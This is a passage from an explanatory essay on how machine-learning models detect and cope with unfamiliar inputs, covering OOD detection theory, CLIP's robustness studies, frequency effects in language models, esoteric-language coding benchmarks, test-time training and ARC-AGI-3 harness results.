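Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining helps. In their tests on ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of the maximum logit was 85% for a small network trained only on ImageNet and 45% for the large DINOv2 model. Dietterich expects foundation models to improve detection because they learn features for most things people know about. A one-wheeled self-balancing electric board may still be new to such a model, but the model probably has features that distinguish the board from a skateboard.

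Some of the improvement may come from pretraining on the supposedly unfamiliar categories. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from a larger dataset, ImageNet-21K, and Li and colleagues found a sudden jump in AUROC for models pretrained on that dataset. Vaze and colleagues noticed a similar advantage in one of their models. The improvement is still useful when a user's unexpected inputs belong to categories already in a huge dataset, but it is weaker evidence that models can detect things that are new to everyone.

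Detection can also work when developers know roughly which outliers to expect. The entomologists using the insect classifier know that their nets also collect leaves and rubbish, and they can photograph plenty of both as examples. These examples only need to resemble the outliers that arrive later, as the cups resembled bottles and cans.

Theorists have studied which assumptions make it possible to detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when an algorithm trained only on familiar data can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error, given enough data, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. The answer depends on which pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions might occur. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they prove that no algorithm can do this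 for all pairs, because the two distributions may overlap. Even without overlap, it is impossible under some conditions.

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which a model can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. For a standard type of neural network and distributions that don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition because each pixel has a limited number of values. But even a small greyscale image of a digit has about 10^1,888 possible versions, so the eventual success that the theory guarantees may require more data than anyone could collect. The theory is more encouraging for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both category and style. The researchers conclude that developers should design different detectors for different situations and not expect a universal one.

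*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows why a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs matters. Even if the two don't overlap, they can be so close together that no finite sample is enough to locate the boundary between them. But if a developer knows that every unfamiliar input is more than some distance τ from every possible familiar one, she can safely accept anything within τ of a training example, because no unfamiliar input can be that close. As she collects more examples, the accepted region grows until it covers nearly all familiar inputs.

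The rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, but it may reject many familiar ones while the sample is small. In one dimension, if familiar inputs cover a range of 10τ, a few well-placed examples are enough. In 100 dimensions, covering a cube with sides of 10τ would take more than 10^100 examples. The method therefore needs a representation in which familiar inputs occupy a compact region and unfamiliar ones are well outside it. A developer can't verify that gap without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs are. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind.

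Li and colleagues are right that the usual scores don't measure whether an input is out-of-distribution, but the scores can still be useful. A developer can use a detector with an AUROC of 0.88 to decide which pictures a person should check first. That AUROC isn't enough to justify letting a program act unsupervised on everything the detector accepts.

### Questions that language models cannot answer

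Scores that work on pictures can be even less informative about text. Li and colleagues took BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on sentence pairs from a source outside its training data, image captions. FPR95 was at least 95% for every logit-based score, so the scores barely helped to tell the two sources apart. However, the captions had the same three possible answers as the training data, so if BART was confident because it could judge them correctly, its confidence was appropriate.

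The problem for a chatbot is often a missing fact rather than unfamiliar text. "When was Adam Kalai born?" resembles thousands of other questions in the training data, but the model may not have learned the answer. The user needs the model to recognise that it lacks this particular fact.

Some models have a mechanism for recognizing unfamiliar inputs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced one in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Certain features led the model to decline questions about people by default, and other features, which responded to familiar names, suppressed that default so the model could answer. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features for an invented person, the model confidently reported that he played chess.

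This resembles what Dietterich and Guyer found in image networks, and it fails in a similar way, because a name can be familiar when the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he had not written.

Training can increase or reduce such mistakes. In 2025 Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 language models with AbstentionBench, which combines 20 datasets that include questions a model should decline to answer, such as those with false premises or missing information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at declining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem.

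Figures that OpenAI published in September 2025 are more encouraging. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The newer model gave almost as many correct answers with about a third of the errors. If it had declined half the questions at random, it would have lost about half of its correct answers too, so it must have declined mostly where it would otherwise have been wrong.

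Kalai and colleagues argue that developers often train this ability away, because most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, and a guess might be right. They suggest stating a confidence level t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. If t is 75%, a correct answer earns one point, an error loses three and "I don't know" scores zero. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 75%.

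A model can more easily follow an instruction to decline to answer when it can check what is missing. In the ClosureBench scenarios, it could read the list of facts in the prompt, but it has no such list of what it learned in training. DeepSeek-V3 guessed Kalai's birthday even when told to answer only if it knew the date.

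## Does training on very large and varied data close the gap?

Dietterich is optimistic about foundation models because a model trained on nearly everything should rarely meet an unfamiliar input. Foundation models train on a large share of the public web, which covers most of what people know about. The insect classifier trained on 54 taxa, whereas a web-scale collection of pictures probably includes thousands of species. Large pretrained networks are also better at detecting unfamiliar images.

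When such a model does well on an unusual test, the training data may already have covered the test, or the model may have learned something that works beyond its data. Either is enough for a user with common inputs. But a company that uses its own private programming language, or a biologist with a species that nobody has photographed, needs a model that generalises, because the training data won't cover their inputs.

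### Why CLIP was more robust

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text, and training adjusts them to give a picture and its own caption similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, a user compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest match. Researchers can therefore test CLIP on ImageNet without training it on ImageNet's labels.

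Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points on the test that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, but CLIP loses only about 6. A fair comparison has to allow for the straight-line relation that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on familiar and on new data. Researchers therefore measure effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on new data exceeds what its accuracy on familiar data would predict:

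ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_familiar(f))

Here β is a curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet models. If CLIP and ordinary models both score 75% on the original test, but CLIP scores 69% on the rebuilt test and the ordinary models score 63%, CLIP's effective robustness is 6 points.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training pictures, their kind, their captions, the phrases users compare pictures with, and the loss that matches pictures to captions. Miller and colleagues' results had already ruled out the number of pictures, since more data of the same kind only moves a model along the line.

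To test whether the captions made CLIP robust, the team recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained some models on the pictures with this text and others on the same pictures with ordinary labels. Accuracy on the shifted tests rose with ImageNet accuracy along roughly the same line for both kinds, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. The team also trained a network on 15 million varied Flickr pictures with almost no language. It learned first from the pictures alone, and then from labels that a simple word search found in 11% of the captions. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions. Changing the phrases or the loss didn't explain the robustness either, which left the variety of the pictures as the main cause.

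### Removing the drawings

Varied training data might help because it teaches a network better features, or because it happens to include the kind of material used in the test. One of CLIP's strong results was on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of the objects in ImageNet. Sketches are unusual for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but they are common on the web, where CLIP's training images came from.

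Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web pictures used to train open versions of CLIP. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches there, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was up to 69% on the duplicated sketches and 35% on those with no similar counterpart.

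To remove this advantage, the team found the picture in ImageNet's training set most similar to each test sketch, then deleted every LAION picture that resembled the sketch more closely than that picture did. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million pictures. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on photographs would score about 14%, so close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's higher score.

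However, many sketches remained in the training data because they didn't closely resemble any test sketch. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole visual domain. They labelled 19,000 web pictures as photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest of the collection. The reduced dataset from the 2023 study turned out to contain at least 11 million renditions. The team then trained CLIP models on different sets of 57 million pictures and tested them on photographs and renditions:

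| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When the training set contained no renditions, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures, which suggests that adding more photographs would not remove it. The sorting was imperfect, but any renditions left among the photographs would have made the drop smaller.

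The two studies are compatible if CLIP needs examples of a style but not of every object in that style. It might learn what dogs look like from photographs and how sketches depict objects from sketches of other things, and then recognise a sketch of a dog. The 2023 study did not rule this out. The model trained only on photographs also generalised to some extent, since 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of categories. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

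### Rare concepts

Even a dataset that covers every style will contain very few pictures of some objects. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five collections of captioned pictures. They counted a picture only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging program also found it. They then compared these counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators. For the CLIP models, accuracy on a concept followed the logarithm of its frequency:

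accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀(number of training pictures of the concept)

Suppose each tenfold increase in pictures of a concept raises accuracy by b = 10 percentage points. Going from 100 pictures to 1,000 then adds 10 points. The next 10 points require another 9,000 pictures, and the 10 after that another 90,000.

The pattern persisted when the researchers removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures. Over two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections, and those that were rare in one collection tended to be rare in the others. Combining several web collections would therefore do little to fill the gaps.

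Udandarao and colleagues made a test, "Let It Wag!", from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. But among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose. The counts also don't establish that rarity caused all of the difference. A wormsnake may be hard to identify even with many training pictures, because it looks like other snakes.

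### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

Frequency also affects language models, even in tasks where it should be irrelevant. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that a system trained to predict the next word would do better when the correct answer was probable text. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to decode messages in a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The rule is equally simple for every message, but GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

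Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

p(answer | message) ∝ p(message | answer) × p(answer)

Suppose a model decodes letters imperfectly, and the correct but odd sentence seems to fit the message ten times better than a common sentence. If the common sentence is 100 times more frequent in ordinary text, the model will still rate it as ten times more probable than the correct one.

GPT-4 also did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. In shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 was given an encoded sentence about something not being planned from the beginning. It decoded the sentence correctly when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply a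 number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it made a mistake when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

A year later, the same group's *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step before answering. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. But the difference between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters. The difference returned on harder problems, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. Both models are now old, and an effect that shrank this much in a year may be smaller still in current ones.

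### Small models with known training data

McCoy and colleagues could only estimate what GPT-4 and o1 had trained on. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained language models from scratch so they would know exactly. The models applied two operations to short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. The models learned to write out the intermediate steps as well as the answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning.

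The team tested three types of change:

- **Task.** Models trained on three of the four ways to apply two operations in a row got 100% of familiar problems exactly right. On the missing combination, moving a letter twice, they got 0.01%.
- **Length.** Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters. They often added or dropped letters to get back to the familiar length.
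- **Format.** Accuracy fell when the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the question, and insertions did the most damage.

The written steps could be unreliable even when the answer was right. Models trained to apply two operations in one order were tested on the reverse order, which gives the same result. They got every answer right, but none of their written steps were correct.

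Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They also prove a bound on the loss in a new setting:

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B √[ log(1/δ) / 2n ]

R̂_train is the average loss on n training examples, B is the largest possible loss, and Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any one set of outcomes. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the test consists entirely of a task that was absent from training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. Like Ben-David's bound, the theorem is consistent with a model failing but doesn't imply that it will.

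There are good reasons to doubt that the results apply to the largest models. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. More importantly, they had only three combinations to learn, so memorising a separate procedure for each one fitted the data as well as learning a general rule for applying any operations in order. A model that trains on millions of different programs, recipes and proofs can't memorise every combination so easily.

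The failures were also easy to repair. The models quickly learned the missing combination when only about 0.015% of the data in further training showed it. A web-sized corpus may well contain that share of examples for many tasks that seem new. Zhao and colleagues also found similar failures in two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, after further training on the letter puzzles. But such narrow training may itself cause a model to treat every problem like the ones it was just trained on.

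### Secret training data and contaminated tests

The largest models are harder to test because their developers keep the training data secret, so outsiders can't be certain that any question is out-of-distribution (OOD). Even with the full data, the term would be hard to apply. Researchers used to make OOD tests for image classifiers by choosing categories that weren't on the training list, but as *OODBench* (2026) points out, models trained on pictures and text from the web have no such list. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that the term is also ambiguous because language models are trained in several phases. A type of question may be rare on the web but common in the examples that developers use to turn a model into a chatbot.

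*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that for language models the distribution includes users' goals, the way they interact with the model and even the scoring rule. If wrong answers start to lose points, a model that learned to guess faces a new task even though the questions are the same. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids these problems by training a small model on simple stories without spelling mistakes, so that any typo is new to it. Zhao and colleagues made the same trade-off, since researchers can be sure what is unfamiliar to a model only if it is small enough for them to train.

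Published tests also carry a risk of contamination, meaning that the training data contained the test questions. If the data are public, researchers can search them for copies, as they did with the sketches. If the data are secret, they can write a new test of the same kind and compare scores. Sharma and Chopra (2026) review several such checks in *EsoLang-Bench*. On GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics problems made to match a widely used older set, some models scored up to 8% lower. On a multiple-choice test, changing the order of the options reduced accuracy by up to 13%. In 2024 Oren and colleagues developed a check based on the order of the questions in a published file. That order is arbitrary, so a model that assigns it a much higher probability than it assigns to shuffled versions has probably trained on the file.

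These checks are designed to catch copies, so they can miss the broader overlap in the CLIP studies, where the training data contained millions of other drawings but no copies of the test sketches.

A model may also rely on patterns peculiar to one test. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared leading models on two tests of causal reasoning. They scored 48.6% to 52.2% on CounterBench, which was close to chance and 29 to 44 points below their scores on CLADDER, an older test. However, a simple classifier that used only superficial features of the questions' wording scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so a high score there would also be weak evidence of causal reasoning.

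### Programming in Brainfuck

Sharma and Chopra looked for tasks that are very unlikely to be common in any training set, and chose programming in esoteric languages, which have almost no commercial use. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which act on a row of memory cells. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, and a Shakespeare program is written as the dialogue of a play. These languages have between 340 and 60,000 times fewer public projects on GitHub than Python does, though they may still appear in the training data.

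The benchmark has 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list. The best models solved all of them in Python, but no model solved more than about 11% in any esoteric language, even when given the documentation and several attempts. Sharma and Chopra attributed the gap mainly to the models' unfamiliarity with these languages, though they acknowledged that the languages are also difficult by design.

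Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models the same problems in four of the five languages, but let them work as agents. The models could keep files, run as many test programs as they liked and submit up to three answers to each problem. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, were very different:

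| Language | Projects on GitHub | Documentation only | Up to five attempts with feedback | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

The low scores in March therefore reflected the conditions of the test more than the limits of the model. The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the unfamiliar Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code. On one problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck and passed every test. The Python code could use named variables to track what each memory cell contained, which is very hard to do in Brainfuck.

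When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this method, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Much of the agents' success came from turning an unfamiliar task into one that their training had covered thoroughly. But they chose this method without being told to, and they still had to work out how to make it follow the rules of another language. The result depended on both coverage and generalisation, so it may be a mistake to ask which one explains it.

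The rarity of a language also didn't determine how well a model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every problem in Whitespace but only 15% in Brainfuck, which has 16 times as many projects on GitHub. A written description of the Python method didn't raise Sonnet's Brainfuck score of 12 problems, but a small library of Python helper functions raised it to 64. The same library raised the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's score only from 4 to 7.

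All six models in the experiment had trained on very large and varied data. They scored within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real Python projects, but their averages in the esoteric languages ranged from 11.3% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to 99.7% for GPT-5.4. Kimi scored higher than Haiku on the Python test, yet Haiku's average in the esoteric languages was more than twice Kimi's. Models with broad training can therefore look almost equally capable on familiar work and still differ greatly in their ability to handle something new.

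## Can a system cope with new situations after training ends?

GPT-5.4 solved nearly every Brainfuck problem without any change to its parameters, because it could run test programs and respond to the results. A system therefore doesn't always need more training to handle something new, and developers can help it adapt in several ways.

Developers can keep updating a system's parameters, also called weights, as new data arrive, so that it retains what it learns. They can also let it train briefly on the current task and then discard the changes, a method called test-time training. Or they can leave the weights unchanged and supply new information through the model's context (everything it receives as input), through notes it has saved, or through tools such as a search engine.

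### Learning new categories on the job

Zhu and colleagues describe a cycle for systems that keep changing their weights. The system rejects inputs that fit none of its categories, groups the rejected inputs into new categories, and learns those categories without losing the old ones. In one of their examples, a hotel's greeting robot meets a guest it doesn't recognise, asks for the guest's name, takes some photographs and adds the guest to the people it can greet.

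The robot can skip the grouping because guests tell it who they are. A self-driving car that stops for an unknown animal gets no such help, so it would have to work out that several of its stored, unlabelled pictures show the same kind of animal.

Learning the new categories is hard because of catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the developer of the cat-or-dog classifier wants to add foxes and continues training on fox pictures alone. Every example has the label "fox", so training can easily reduce the loss by raising the score for "fox" on every picture. The program starts to label cats and dogs as foxes, and because the new training set contains no cats or dogs, these errors don't raise the loss.

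Forgetting also happens when the new data are less lopsided, because old and new tasks share weights. In a toy model with a single weight w, suppose the loss is (w − 1)² on the old task and (w − 3)² on the new one. Training on the old task sets w to 1. Training on the new task alone then moves w to 3, which raises the loss on the old task from 0 to 4. Training on both together would set w to 2, with a loss of 1 on each. A large network has so many weights that some setting may suit both tasks well, but training on the new data alone doesn't favor that setting over one that suits only the new task.

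Developers can reduce forgetting by keeping some old examples and mixing them with the new ones. They can also freeze the layers that compute features and represent each category by a prototype, the average features of its examples. To add foxes, they then only need to store another average. But features that separate cats from dogs may not separate dogs from foxes, so some dogs may be closer to the fox prototype than to the dog prototype.

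Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), in *Open Horizons*, tested rejection and learning on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. For rejection, they treated six categories as known and four as unknown, and trained simple classifiers on the features of three frozen, pretrained networks. They set the threshold for each scoring method to reject 95% of the unknown images, then measured how many known images it accepted. The best method accepted 62.4% with CLIP's features, but no method accepted more than 15.3% with those of ResNet-50, an older network pretrained on ImageNet. CLIP's training data probably included the unknown categories, since they were frogs, horses, ships and trucks, which are common on the web.

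The grouping would be difficult even with CLIP's result. If known pictures were ten times as common as unknown ones, only a fifth of the pictures the system rejected at that threshold would show anything new.

Bhatti and colleagues tested learning by training networks on seven categories and then adding three more, one at a time. The best method, ConCM, adjusts the prototypes of new categories using patterns found in the old ones. Its accuracy over all ten categories was 72.2% with one labelled example of each new category, 83.2% with five and 84.7% with ten. Another method, SPPR, reached 52.1% with ten examples and began to confuse some of the old categories. A network that received no update scored 43.0%.

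The difference between 43.0% and 84.7% overstates what the new examples added, because the network without an update was already less accurate on the original seven categories, at 61.4% compared with 94.2% for ConCM's network. Without learning the new categories, ConCM's network would have scored about 66% (0.7 × 94.2%) on all ten. The new examples therefore added about 19 percentage points, which is still a lot for 30 labelled pictures. The study was a class project that used simplified versions of the methods. People supplied the labels for the new categories, so the experiments did not test whether a system could find those categories itself.

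### Training on a single puzzle

Test-time training has had its best-known successes on ARC, the puzzles that Lehman and colleagues cited as a weakness of language models. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every enclosed area with yellow", and apply it to a new grid.

A system that uses test-time training treats those pairs as a tiny training set. It can make more examples by rotating the grids or swapping their colours. It then repeats this update a number of times:

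θ′ = θ − η ∇ Σᵢ ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

The sum runs over the puzzle's own pairs, ∇ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The system uses the adjusted weights θ′ to answer, then goes back to the original θ for the next puzzle. Forgetting matters less here, because the changes only have to last for one puzzle.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the history of competitions on these puzzles. The 2020 winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, test-time training raised the best score to 53.5%. On a harder second set, the 2025 winners reached 24% using test-time training and artificial practice puzzles. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% on that set in 2026.

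The method needs solved examples of the task at hand. An ARC puzzle includes them, but a self-driving car has none when it approaches an unlit traffic light during its first power cut.

### New information for a frozen model

In ordinary use, a language model's weights don't change. Its output, however, depends on its context as well as its weights. For an agent that acts in some environment, we can write this as

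aₜ = f_θ(hₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

Here hₜ is the history up to step t, aₜ is the action the model chooses, and oₜ₊₁ is what it observes next. The weights θ stay the same, but the history grows and can contain facts that didn't exist when training ended. If someone invents a card game this morning and pastes its rules into a chatbot, the chatbot can use those rules in its next answer. Researchers call this in-context learning.

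Freezing a model's weights fixes how it turns a history into an action, but not which histories it will receive, so a frozen model is not a closed system. A computer's processor is also fixed when it leaves the factory, yet it can run programs that people write years later. The model may still respond badly to a history unlike any in its training, so researchers have to test whether it does.

Tools extend this ability, because a model can write a program, run it and add the result to its context. Much also depends on the harness, the software that passes the model its observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. For example, the model can't use an observation that the harness has deleted.

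### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well an agent learns an unfamiliar game while playing it. It contains 135 small games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that they can turn and dip a bucket to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner.

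The designers excluded letters, numbers and cultural symbols, and tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. They also compared the games with each other. Two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The 110 private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. If a typical successful human needed h actions to complete a level and the agent needed a, the agent's score for that level is

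(h / a)²

with a limit on the extra credit for beating the human. If the human needed 10 actions and the machine 100, the machine scores (10/100)², or 1%. With 20 actions it would score 25%. Squaring the ratio penalises agents that try everything until something works. To save money, official runs also stop an agent after about five times the human number of actions, so in practice the machine in this example would be stopped at 50 and score nothing. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

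ARC Prize describes all the games as solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people completed each one, not that most people could. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. Twelve of the 14 people who tried one game failed to complete it. The human baseline for each level also excludes people who didn't complete that level.

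In a forum post, momom2 compared this design to "p-hacking", adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result, because it favours humans and penalises anything slightly worse. This is a reasonable objection to the headline comparison between humans at 100% and machines below 1%. But the scoring doesn't explain why machines did so badly at first, because an agent that matched the human baseline on the first of five levels in every game and then got stuck would have scored 6.7%.

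### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%, without the files and test programs that had helped it with the unfamiliar programming languages.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's later analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two newer models that still scored below 1%. In the bucket game, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its sixth step that one action turned the container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two facts into a winning strategy. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. Misled by what it had learned about old arcade games in training, GPT-5.5 interpreted a game about key combinations as Breakout and played it that way.

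Scores then rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep, while the provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of the game.

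ARC Prize's *Results* confirms the 100% in an entry dated 17 November. The table doesn't name the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the earlier score with the adapter. Faisal, reporting on results ARC Prize released on 4 December, says that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter to reach 100%, and attributes the 70.3% and 81.2% to the standard harness. Many models remain far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 81.7% on the second set of grid puzzles but only 2.55% on the games.

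### How much was the harness?

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could finish commercial video games but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traces much of the problem to the official harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and brief notes, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, and Sol could no longer consult its first moves. If each cell takes one character, a picture of the grid takes 4,096, and about 42 pictures fill the available space.

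OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarise older material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 was scored on private games, which are harder.

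François Chollet, who created the original ARC puzzles, replied that settings available to every customer are fair if they were not developed for the test. He objected to harnesses built to beat the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. The provider adapter fits his description of a fair setting, and its effect on Astra was large:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
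|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | – | 96.7% |

The bottom row comes from Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. Constantin also objects to the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses.

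That objection is right, but the article's title is too strong. The adapter contains no information about the games and chooses no moves. It preserves what the model has already worked out, much as human testers remember their last move. The choice of model also made a big difference in both setups. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the private games and Astra scored 62.7%. With reasoning retained, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the private ones.

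A harness designed for the games, however, can contain its builders' own ideas about how to play. Researchers at Duke University built one that let a model search its past observations with Python code. In a version of a game called TR87, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it.

The Duke team built the harness using three games other than TR87 and BP35, and the *ARC-AGI-3* report states that they had no access to the rest at the time. The harness therefore transferred to at least one game that its builders had not seen, although The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* presents the result as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one. People also completed BP35 less often (2 of 14) than TR87 (6 of 12). The result shows that a hand-built strategy may suit some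 games and be useless in others, which is a good reason to test on many games.

By late July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed several hand-built agents with reported scores of 99% to 100% on the public games. One of them, Retrodict, must check that a proposed rule explains everything it has recorded before it makes another move. This is a sensible way to learn an unfamiliar game, but high scores on the public games are weak evidence that it works, because builders can study those games in advance. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

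### Training on the genre

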